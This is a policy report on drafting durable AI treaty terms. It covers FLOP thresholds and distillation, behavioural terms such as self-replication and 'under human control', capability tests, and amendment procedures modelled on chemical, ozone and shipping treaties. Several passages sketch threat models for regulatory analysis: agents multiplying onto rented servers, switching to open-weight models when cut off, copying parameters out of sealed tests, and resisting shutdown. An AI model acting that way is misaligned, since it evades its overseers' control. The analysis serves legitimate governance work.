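The European Commission uses 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The strictest proposed ban sets its threshold at 10²⁴, the EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵, and the former American reporting threshold was 10²⁶.

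Counting the compute used to generate data raises the total by two-thirds but does not put the student over any new threshold. Counting the teacher's training compute multiplies the total by about a hundred and puts the student well over a ban threshold of 10²⁴. That seems right if the student is dangerous, but the same rule would add 5 × 10²⁵ to every model that learned anything from that teacher, including a tiny one that sorts email. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be no better, because each student's total would fall whenever someone trained another student from the same teacher.

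A working 10²⁴ ban would prevent the training of new teacher models of this size, so the gap would come from teachers that already existed when the treaty took effect or that a state outside the treaty had trained. Models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, are especially hard to withdraw.

### How closely open models follow

Those open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of them had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. These figures may understate the lag, because *How far behind are open models* measured four to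 six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Some open models also reach similar capability with far less training compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If those estimates are right (the one for GPT-5 is speculative), the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between two models with nearly equal scores, whereas a threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered both.

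The comparison cannot show how much of this came from distillation and how much from ordinary algorithmic progress. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### How existing rules count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) mention pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues propose making this workable through an "inclusionary-by-default" rule, under which computation counts unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. In doubtful cases, the test for including computation is whether it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

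AlphaGo Zero's search counts under this test because the program's own current ability shaped the games it learned from. Running a teacher model that supplies probabilities for a particular student model also counts. Ordinary synthetic text does not, because a developer could reuse it to train other models, much like a dataset written by people. Erben and colleagues add that an auditor could hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model had written. They acknowledge that this exclusion fits poorly with the recital's mention of synthetic data.

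The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow the recital more closely. For the systemic-risk threshold, a company should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples the company discards. The company need not count compute used to generate public synthetic data, train a teacher model, or run experiments that helped only by informing its researchers.

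The proposal by Erben and colleagues gives a total of 3 × 10²³ for the invented student, because the teacher supplied reusable text. The European Commission's rule gives 5 × 10²³ if the text is private and 3 × 10²³ if it is public. The student's official total can therefore depend on whether the text was published, which does not affect what the student can do. Both rules give totals far below the 5.05 × 10²⁵ that includes the teacher.

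Erben and colleagues also count compute for combined models differently from the European Commission. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for practicality, and get 10²⁵. The Commission would add them up and get 10²⁶. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, while the Commission allows an error of only 30% in a company's estimate.

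The guidelines do settle one problem raised earlier, that of a model whose developer updates it every night. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the compute used for the nightly updates counts toward the model's total.

### Whether broader counting closes the gaps

Counting more of the computation behind a model would partly solve these problems. If a treaty included computation by default, it would cover self-generated data without its drafters having to name every method of producing it, and a company could not leave out most of its computation by calling it data preparation. But a broader count would still miss most of the effect of inference and of post-training that uses little computation, and it could include the computation used to train teacher models only by also covering many harmless student models.

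Someone also has to decide how the rule applies to each new method. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers, a teacher model scores them, the student learns from the scores, and the cycle repeats. The student's current state shapes the data, so the teacher's work counts under the test that Erben and colleagues propose. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026) describes a variant in which the student writes all its answers before training begins and the teacher scores them once. In one test, this variant took 5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), compared with 57 for the standard method. The answers depend on the student's starting state but not on how it changes during training, and a developer can reuse them with other teachers but only for the same student. A similar case in the 2025 study suggests that the answers should count, but a company could reasonably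 argue otherwise.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a method that combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Each update takes two forward passes (runs of a model on some text) and one backward pass (which works out how to change the parameters), the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, but one of the forward passes goes through a teacher model instead of a reference model. The compute count per update is almost the same for both methods, although in the combined method the student is taking in ability that the teacher already has.

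Erben and colleagues expect this to continue. They write that a year earlier they probably would not have foreseen how much compute DeepSeek put into post-training, and that cumulative compute could become "a perpetual regulatory challenge requiring frequent reassessment". They also warn that each definition gives developers a reason to prefer designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

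The EU can manage this problem because the Commission can revise its guidelines whenever it needs to, and can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its total is below the threshold. A treaty would include neither power unless its drafters provided for it. The parties would have to agree on whether to count each doubtful method, and a state whose companies relied on one would have good reason to argue against counting it. Broadening the counting rule also makes an existing limit stricter. If the parties set a limit of 10²⁴ with only the student model's own training in mind, and later decide to include data generation, some permitted runs become illegal even though the number is unchanged. A state that dislikes the result could call the new counting rule an amendment and refuse to be bound by it.

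## How behavioural terms shift when AI systems are built differently

A rule about behaviour avoids most of the trouble with counting computation. If a treaty bans AI that copies itself onto new machines without permission, the ban applies regardless of how many FLOP the system took to train, whether it learned from a stronger model, or how long it reasons before acting. The model in the opening example that falls below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still be covered by a ban on something it can do. As algorithms improve, such a rule covers more systems, because more of them can do what it forbids.

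A behavioural term still depends on assumptions about technology, which are easier to overlook than a numerical threshold. "Self-replicating" makes sense only if people agree on what counts as the system's self, and "autonomous" only if they can tell the machine's work from the operator's. These assumptions can fail when developers build systems differently, even if the wording of the definition stays the same.

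### Four terms and the designs that unsettle them

John von Neumann brought the idea of self-replication into computing in the late 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. On networks, the term came to mean a program that copies its files to another computer and starts them there, as the Morris worm did across the early internet in 1988. For an AI model, the equivalent is copying its parameters to a server that the model's owner does not control. An inspector can look for such a copy because the files are very large and have to be stored somewhere.

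But many AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) never handle their model's parameters. The agent is a small program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers. It could open an account, rent a cheap machine and start a second agent with the same instructions, memory and access to the hosted model. Soon there might be two hundred agents, without anyone having copied the parameters. One government could call this placing more orders with a service, while another could reply that everything that matters has multiplied. There is a decent argument for leaving hosted copies out of a ban, because the host can stop all two hundred by closing an account, which it can't do with stolen parameters. That argument would fail if agents learned to switch to an open-weight model whenever a host cut them off.

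The meaning of "self-improvement" has shifted in a similar way. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and later writers often pictured a single program rewriting its own code. In a laboratory that automates its research, by contrast, many copies of a model write training code, produce data and run experiments for a successor, while people choose the general direction. A ban on self-improvement would not cover this process if read literally, because the old model's parameters never change, but a loose reading would put any laboratory whose programmers use a coding assistant in breach.

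A drafter who sets a threshold, such as AI doing more than half of the research, would also have to define how to measure that share. If AI writes 90% of the code and people choose every experiment, AI's share is 90% when measured by code and zero when measured by choice of experiments. The test that Cunningham and colleagues use, whether progress would accelerate on its own, would still apply if AI systems were built differently. But it needs data that only the laboratories have, and even then it gives a rough answer.

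"Autonomous" first suggested one machine acting without an operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes a clear example, the Israeli Harpy. The crew launches it into an area and has no part in choosing the target once the search begins. The Harpy circles, searching for radar signals. If a signal matches one in its stored library of hostile air defences, it dives on the source, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

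A team of software agents has no such clear handover. A coordinating agent may divide a job among fifty others, check their work and report to a person, who approves the result. The fifty agents take their orders from software. A person is in charge of the team as a whole, but may see only a one-page summary of a thousand actions. If "autonomous" means that no human takes part, a company can keep its system from being classed as autonomous by paying someone to click "approve".

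Governments preferred the phrase "under human control" in 2026. Xi used it at a White House meeting in September, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Trump resisted curbs on AI at the same meeting, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders reached an understanding on military decisions in November, but neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

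The phrase "human control" suggests a person who can see what a machine is doing and stop it. Suppose one supervisor oversees 500 agents that each make 200 decisions in an eight-hour day. The supervisor then has less than a third of a second for each of the 100,000 decisions, and can still shut down all the agents but can no longer follow what they do. Rival governments could disagree in good faith about whether these agents are under human control.

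A weapon can be both autonomous and under human control under the December 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). *Rolling text* (2025) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without a human operator's intervention, and requires states to keep it under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To do this, states should, among other things, limit the duration and area of its operations, make sure that they can deactivate it in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission by learning in the field. Turkey told the group in September 2026, according to a machine-made UN transcript, that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

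### Model, agent or group

Much of this disagreement is about which thing the term applies to. Suppose a company runs 200 agents on one hosted model, and one agent starts 50 more on rented machines. Together, the agents write and test the training code for the company's next model. Every Friday a manager reads a summary and approves the following week's plan.

| Term | Model alone | One agent (model plus tools) | Whole group |
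|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating | No, nobody copied its parameters | Yes, for the agent that started the others | Yes, it grew from 200 to 250 |
| Self-improving | No, its parameters are the same | No, each agent wrote a little of the code | Yes, once it runs on the new model |
| Autonomous | No, it only answers requests | Largely, it works for days without a human instruction | Disputable, since the manager approves each plan |
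| Under human control | Yes, the company can switch it off | Yes, the company can stop it | Disputable, since the manager cannot follow its work |

A treaty that applied its terms to models would be the easiest to administer, because a model is a file that an inspector can identify and a developer can test before release. In this example, however, neither the inspector nor the developer would find a violation in the model.

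Applying behavioural terms to a model plus its tools comes closer to what people fear, but the tools change more often than the model does. A customer who gives an agent access to a payment card may also give it the means to rent servers, which can bring the model under the definition without its developer knowing. Worrying behaviour often appears in groups of agents, but a group may have no clear boundary. If agents from four companies pass jobs to one another, a tribunal would have to decide whether they are one system or four, and which government is responsible for them.

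### When a modified model counts as new

Even if the parties agree to judge models, they have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A tester examines one version, and the developer may release another the following week. The old result stands if the new version counts as the same model, but otherwise somebody has to repeat the tests, perhaps every week.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rough guide, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few modifications use close to that much. The AllenAI training stage that raised Tülu's benchmark average by three points used about one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. A developer could train a model to hack, or to stop refusing dangerous requests, and stay far below the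 threshold.

A treaty could instead use changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The European Commission has published a set of studies that includes a framework for doing this. Such a rule could cover cheap training that made a large difference. However, the result would depend on which behaviours the testers compared, and tests chosen in 2025 will not detect a new ability that nobody had thought of then. The parties would also need to compare each version with the last one they had fully tested. If they compared it only with the previous version, a hundred small changes could add up to a very different model without any of them triggering a review.

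The weapons draft takes a less technical approach, under which states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Because the clause refers to functions and names no test, it should remain applicable as the technology changes. The drawback is that the state making the modification also judges whether the impact is significant.

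### How capability tests expire

To enforce a behavioural term before any harm occurs, officials need a test and a pass mark, but AI systems can quickly pass a mark set well above their current scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and the best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. Suppose that negotiators that month had treated a score of 50% as a sign of dangerous general reasoning ability and banned any model able to reach it. The mark would have seemed remote. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning so easy for new models that its scores no longer distinguished them. The rise took 14 months, whereas the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years to enter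 into force.

A model passing the mark does not by itself show that the test is out of date. If 50% was the point of danger, the ban would have started to apply as its drafters intended. But in July 2025 nobody had seen a model that scored 50%, so nobody could know what else such a model could do. The link between the score and the danger was a guess based on much weaker systems. A model above the mark might be good at mathematics but harmless in the ways that worried the negotiators. A developer might also train a model on hacking and make it dangerous even though it scores below the mark.

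The result also depends on the resources the tester gives the model. In the hacking tests described earlier, a larger token budget let GPT-5.3 Codex handle tasks that take humans more than ten hours, instead of about three. Under an eight-hour limit, the model would be legal on the smaller budget and banned on the larger one. Tools can matter just as much, since a model that fails a calculation in text alone may get it right once it can run a program.

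A treaty could fix the budget and tools used in testing, which would make results comparable from year to year. But if tokens then became ten times cheaper, people would use ten times as many, and the official test would no longer reflect how people used the model. Letting testers use the best current methods avoids this, but a model they cleared in January could be refused clearance in June with its parameters unchanged. Although success on a test task shows that a system can do it, failure shows only that the system could not do it with the tools and budget used at the time.

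### The OECD's revised definition of an AI system

Governments have already had to revise one general definition of AI because the technology changed. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich democracies, adopted principles for AI that defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition did not mention any technique, so it should have remained accurate as techniques changed.

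The OECD's earlier definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", which on a strict reading could have excluded ChatGPT. The OECD explains that developers do not explicitly program the objectives of a model like this, which acquires them partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The new version, which the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead.

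The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generated text and images, although it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It described a system as inferring from its input how to produce outputs, and recognised that some systems continue to adapt after release. It changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, reasoning that virtual environments are real too.

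The OECD revised its definition four and a half years after adopting the original and less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for an intergovernmental body. The change was easier to make because OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so no parliament had to ratify the new wording and no member took on a new legal obligation. The OECD's council had already ordered a report on the principles within five years, but member countries agreed to update the definition urgently without waiting for it.

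The revised wording then spread into binding law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's framework convention, both from 2024, use almost the same definition. The OECD had hoped for this alignment, which helps companies that operate in many countries. But if the OECD revises its text again, the definitions will diverge unless the EU passes new legislation and the parties to the convention amend it.

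The definition is also durable partly because it is so broad. It covers both a spam filter and the most capable model in existence, and the OECD leaves the harder questions of application to an explanatory memorandum published the following March (OECD, 2024). Such a definition is enough for general principles, but a ban would need another term to pick out the dangerous systems, and that term would have all the problems described above.

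### The working definition of autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have tried to define lethal autonomous weapons systems, a kind of AI system that many governments want to restrict. In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the group's Dutch chair led it through successive versions of a "rolling text" from 2024.

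Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, compares the newer drafts with an older wording that described weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention (Sari 2026). Several of the changes since then concern what counts as one system. A draft from November 2024 referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and other components. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that this implied a single physical unit. By December 2025 the phrase was "functionally integrated combination", which could include a drone, a distant radar and a server.

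The version that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair said that this meant much the same as the earlier wording. Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The earlier wording covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A missile battery may receive data from a weather station, but it can fire without them, so the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target in one attack and a different sensor in the next, so it is not always possible to list the weapon's parts in advance. States might even have to carry out the legal review that international law requires for new weapons on equipment that is not a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw. The new wording can still apply when designs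 change, but it leaves the system without a fixed boundary.

In May 2025 the group also dropped "identify" from the list of things the weapon does, then restored it in December. This matters because the list uses "and". If a weapon must identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, a token human contribution to any one of these could take it outside the definition. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Sari argues that the list is mistaken because people and machines share the work of identifying and selecting. People write Harpy's library of radar signals, and the weapon finds the match. The machine's share is larger with the SPICE-250, a newer Israeli weapon, which learns what a type of target looks like and searches for it with a camera. Sari warns that "regulatory formulas matched to today's allocation will age quickly" and would go back to "select and engage", with selection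 read broadly.

The group also had to choose whether its definition would depend on what a weapon can do or on how people use it. The United States (2020) had given the group the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous if the operator sends it to search an area for tanks. Before the group adopted the 2026 text, its chair stated for the record that the definition depends on capability, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. A software update could therefore bring a missile within the definition before anyone used the new function. Use may still matter in borderline cases. The chair distinguished between attackers picking out a particular formation and a weapon selecting its own target within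 a class, and said that the latter does not take a weapon outside the definition.

The drafters allowed for change. The December 2025 draft left room for "potential modification" of the definition and for excluding some types of system, and the chair described the final wording as a "working characterization". In an August 2026 working paper, however, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the characterisation essential and asked states not to weaken or narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

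Nearly 130 countries agreed to the September text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the group's progress, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold reported that a clear majority at the November review conference at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia's objections then led to the removal of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate". After three years of drafting, the states have a definition but no binding rule that uses it. Any revision within the same forum will again need consensus, so each state that could block the treaty can also block an update to the definition. The same veto also prevents a majority from narrowing the definition.

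### Early checks and lasting terms

These cases suggest a trade-off between checking a system in advance and using a term that stays reliable when developers change how they build AI. An advance check needs something observable that tends to go with the danger, such as a FLOP count or a test score, but that connection depends on current methods and weakens when they change. A term that names the danger itself does not rely on that connection, but often nobody can be sure it applies until the danger is close or has already arrived.

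| What the treaty refers to | Earliest reliable check | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Before training | Better algorithms, distillation, heavier inference |
| A score of 50% on a benchmark | After training | Stronger models, new tools, larger budgets |
| Ability to copy its own parameters | After training, in a sealed test | Agents that run on hosted models |
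| "Under human control" | When somebody tries to intervene | Shifting views of how much control is enough |
| Causing a mass-casualty attack | After the attack | Very little |

Purpose-based definitions also tend to last, but they may be hard to apply until someone reveals the purpose. This problem is worst for a ban that defines superintelligence by what it could do to humanity, because a test confirming that a system meets the definition might cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

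The trade-off has some useful exceptions. A commander can set the weapons draft's limits on duration, area and number of engagements, and a reviewer can check them before an operation. Better algorithms do not erode these limits as they erode a compute threshold, because the limits restrict what the weapon may do rather than serving as a proxy for its capability. The limits can still loosen slightly in effect, since a fast swarm does more in an hour than a single slow drone. Engineers can also test in advance whether operators can switch a system off, as a rule might require, whatever technique the developer used. They would have to repeat the test on systems capable of resisting shutdown or running elsewhere.

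A direct test of the forbidden act is a partial exception. If a model copies its parameters out of a sealed test network, it has the ability that the treaty names, and no later change in training methods will make that finding wrong. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the model may only have needed better tools.

The OECD's definition avoids the trade-off in a less helpful way. It is clear in advance that the definition covers language models, and it will probably last for years, but it is too broad to identify what a treaty should ban. Other terms are neither easy to test for nor stable in meaning. "Superintelligence" was already hard to test for before the White House began using it for AI in general.

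## Technical annexes and fast amendment procedures

The states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva can update their working definition only if none of them objects. Drafters faced a similar difficulty with older treaties on chemicals, ozone, shipping and drugs. They put the main duties, such as phasing out a group of gases, in provisions that rarely change, and allowed an easier amendment procedure for details such as which gases and how fast, usually by placing them in a technical annex.

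A fast procedure can stop a state like C in the earlier example from keeping an old FLOP limit, because when it joins, each state agrees that later changes made in the specified way will bind it. That is a lot to ask of a parliament, which ratifies the treaty once and may never vote on what the treaty later requires. Drafters therefore tend to reserve these procedures for matters governments regard as technical.

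### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists called Schedules. Schedule 1 lists the most toxic chemicals known as weapons and some of their ingredients. States must declare their facilities for making these chemicals and accept inspections. *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), issued by the OPCW, which administers the convention, states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban depends on a chemical's purpose, so a poison can be illegal without being on any list.

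Article XV of the convention provides two ways to change the text. An ordinary amendment needs a majority of all parties at a special conference, with no party voting against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

Technical changes to the annexes follow a faster route:

1. Any party may propose a change.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
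4. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days.
5. If a party does object, the next annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.
6. A change approved by either route binds every party 180 days after the Director-General notifies them.

An unopposed change can therefore take effect about a year after a state proposes it. No state has to ratify the change, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms.

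States first used this route to change the Schedules after the Salisbury poisoning. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed and that the Schedules did not list. Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until the end of 2019, gives most of the dates below in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

| Date | Event |
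|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | A nerve agent poisons Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England |
| 4 April 2018 | Guatemala asks whether the case might lead to a change in the Schedules |
| 30 June 2018 | The same agent poisons two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom dies |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
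| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own five-part proposal |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the three-country proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adopting it, and Russia dissociates itself without blocking consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject Russia's proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second |
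| 27 November 2019 | The full conference adopts the three-country proposal and a modified Russian one |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force for every party |

Russia's objection came 85 days after the Council's recommendation, just inside the deadline. Without it, the three-country proposal would have taken effect around mid-October 2019. The objection delayed the change by about eight months but did not amount to a veto. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the conference's decision on the joint proposal, notes that a party had objected and then adopts the change. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is the companion decision on Russia's proposal. Kelle writes that the chair brought down the gavel once for both. Two-thirds of the conference could have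 outvoted Russia, so Russia probably found a bargain more attractive than continued resistance.

Domestic rules took longer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) did not publish regulations reflecting the new entries until January 2021, seven months after the entries took effect internationally. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change entered into force for Canada, although under Article XV it had bound all parties since June 2020.

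Most of the delay came before anyone proposed an amendment. Descriptions of Novichok nerve agents appeared in open literature long before 2018, and the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but had no information they could verify. After the Salisbury poisoning, states took another seven months to start the procedure. Russia suggested in April 2018 that the Director-General draft a change to the Schedules, but only a party can formally propose one.

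The new entries also soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the Schedules. The drafters had tried to cover variants by listing whole families of chemicals, so that one entry covers every combination of certain interchangeable parts. But according to Kelle, the agent used on Navalny combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. A list of AI techniques could have the same gap if developers combined parts of two listed methods into one that fits neither entry.

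### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol controls gases that damage the ozone layer. Its main articles limit how much of each gas a country may produce and consume, and its annexes list the gases. The limits are easier to change than the lists, even though the limits are in the main articles. Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can vote to change the limits (an "adjustment"), but adding a gas to an annex takes a formal amendment under Article 2(10). The update lag depends on which procedure applies to a provision, not on where drafters place it in the document.

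Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, and parties base their proposals on these assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If all efforts at consensus fail, the parties can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them.

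The voting rule used to require the support of parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled gases, rather than majorities in both groups, according to the 1990 amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. A comparable rule for AI, based on shares of the world's computing power, would let one or two countries block any change.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect fairly quickly. Parties adopted one in Quito in November 2018, the UN sent out notice of it on 21 December, and it took effect on 21 June 2019 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018). The first adjustments were adopted on 29 June 1990 and entered into force just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Including the six months' notice before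 adoption, a change takes about 14 months.

The parties have used this power to tighten limits greatly. The 1987 text required richer countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996, except for agreed essential uses. The adjustment adopted in Quito loosened limits on a different group of gases by adding narrow exceptions for fire-protection equipment, rocket-engine manufacture and sprays for treating burns. An AI treaty would need both kinds of change, since a compute threshold can come to cover too many systems or too few.

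However, the procedure could not restrict hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted as substitutes for the older refrigerants. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the Protocol's lists, so there was no limit on them to adjust. IISD's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), which covers the meeting that finally dealt with HFCs, traces the negotiations back to 2009, when Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment. The United States, Mexico and Canada followed with a joint proposal in 2010. Meetings in 2012 and 2013 ended without agreement, and the parties did not adopt a plan for negotiating until 2015.

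Money was a large part of the dispute. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that India's proposed timetable for developing countries would cost the fund that supports them between $9.3 billion and $14.2 billion by 2050, compared with $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion for the North American proposal. Countries with very hot climates also wanted an exemption because they depend heavily on air conditioning. Delegates reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, after negotiating through the night.

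The Kigali Amendment was adopted on 15 October 2016 and entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024). It needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force, under the clause quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. By November 2025, 169 had done so, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). In August 2026, Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 parties, so almost ten years after Kigali some still have no obligation to reduce HFCs.

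The amendment also extended the adjustment clause to HFCs, so parties that have accepted the amendment can now tighten their HFC limits by vote. In an AI treaty with the same structure, lowering a training limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be an adjustment. Adding a first limit on inference compute would require an amendment, as adding HFCs did, and might take as long.

The drafters chose this division. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows new families of chemicals to be added through its fast route. But governments are more willing to be outvoted when little depends on the result, and adding a chemical to Schedule 1 mostly means more declarations and inspections for an industry that hardly makes it. Adding HFCs meant replacing the refrigerants in much of the world's cooling equipment.

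### Shipping and tacit acceptance

Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment entered into force once two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Between 1966 and 1973, the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted six sets of amendments, none of which took effect. The main cause was slow acceptance rather than outright opposition. Acceptance took paperwork and sometimes legislation, governments had more pressing business, and each new party to the convention raised the number of acceptances required.

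The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. Any party can propose a change to the technical annex, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before considering it. An enlarged committee adopts the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The change is then treated as accepted after a period of normally two years, and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance.

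MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, has a similar rule with a minimum of ten months for objections, and a change to one of its annexes can enter into force 16 months after adoption. In 2008 the parties used this procedure to adopt a cut in the global sulphur limit for ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, to take effect in 2020 unless a review found that too little suitable fuel would be available. After the review, the IMO confirmed the date in 2016, and the lower limit applied from 1 January 2020.

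Tacit acceptance, unlike the ozone adjustment procedure, lets a party opt out of a change by objecting in time, even if every other party is bound. Opt-outs weaken shipping rules less than they might weaken rules in other fields, because ships have to enter foreign ports. Under MARPOL, a port state must treat ships from countries not bound by a rule no more favourably than ships covered by it, so an objecting country's shipowners often have to comply anyway. An AI training run can take place entirely within one country, so a state that objected to a lower FLOP limit could continue training above it at home. Other states would need a different means of pressure, such as refusing to sell that state chips.

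Silence also counts as acceptance only after members vote to adopt an amendment, and a simple majority can postpone that vote. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have set an emissions standard for marine fuels and charged ships that missed it. Members were due to vote in October on adopting it as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, but a motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so the period for objections did not begin.

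The framework survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In a later working group, however, several delegations argued that a scheme with compulsory payments did not belong in Annex VI (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*). The objection matters because tacit acceptance applies to changes in existing annexes. A new annex would need two-thirds of the parties to accept it explicitly, the kind of rule that had failed in the 1960s.

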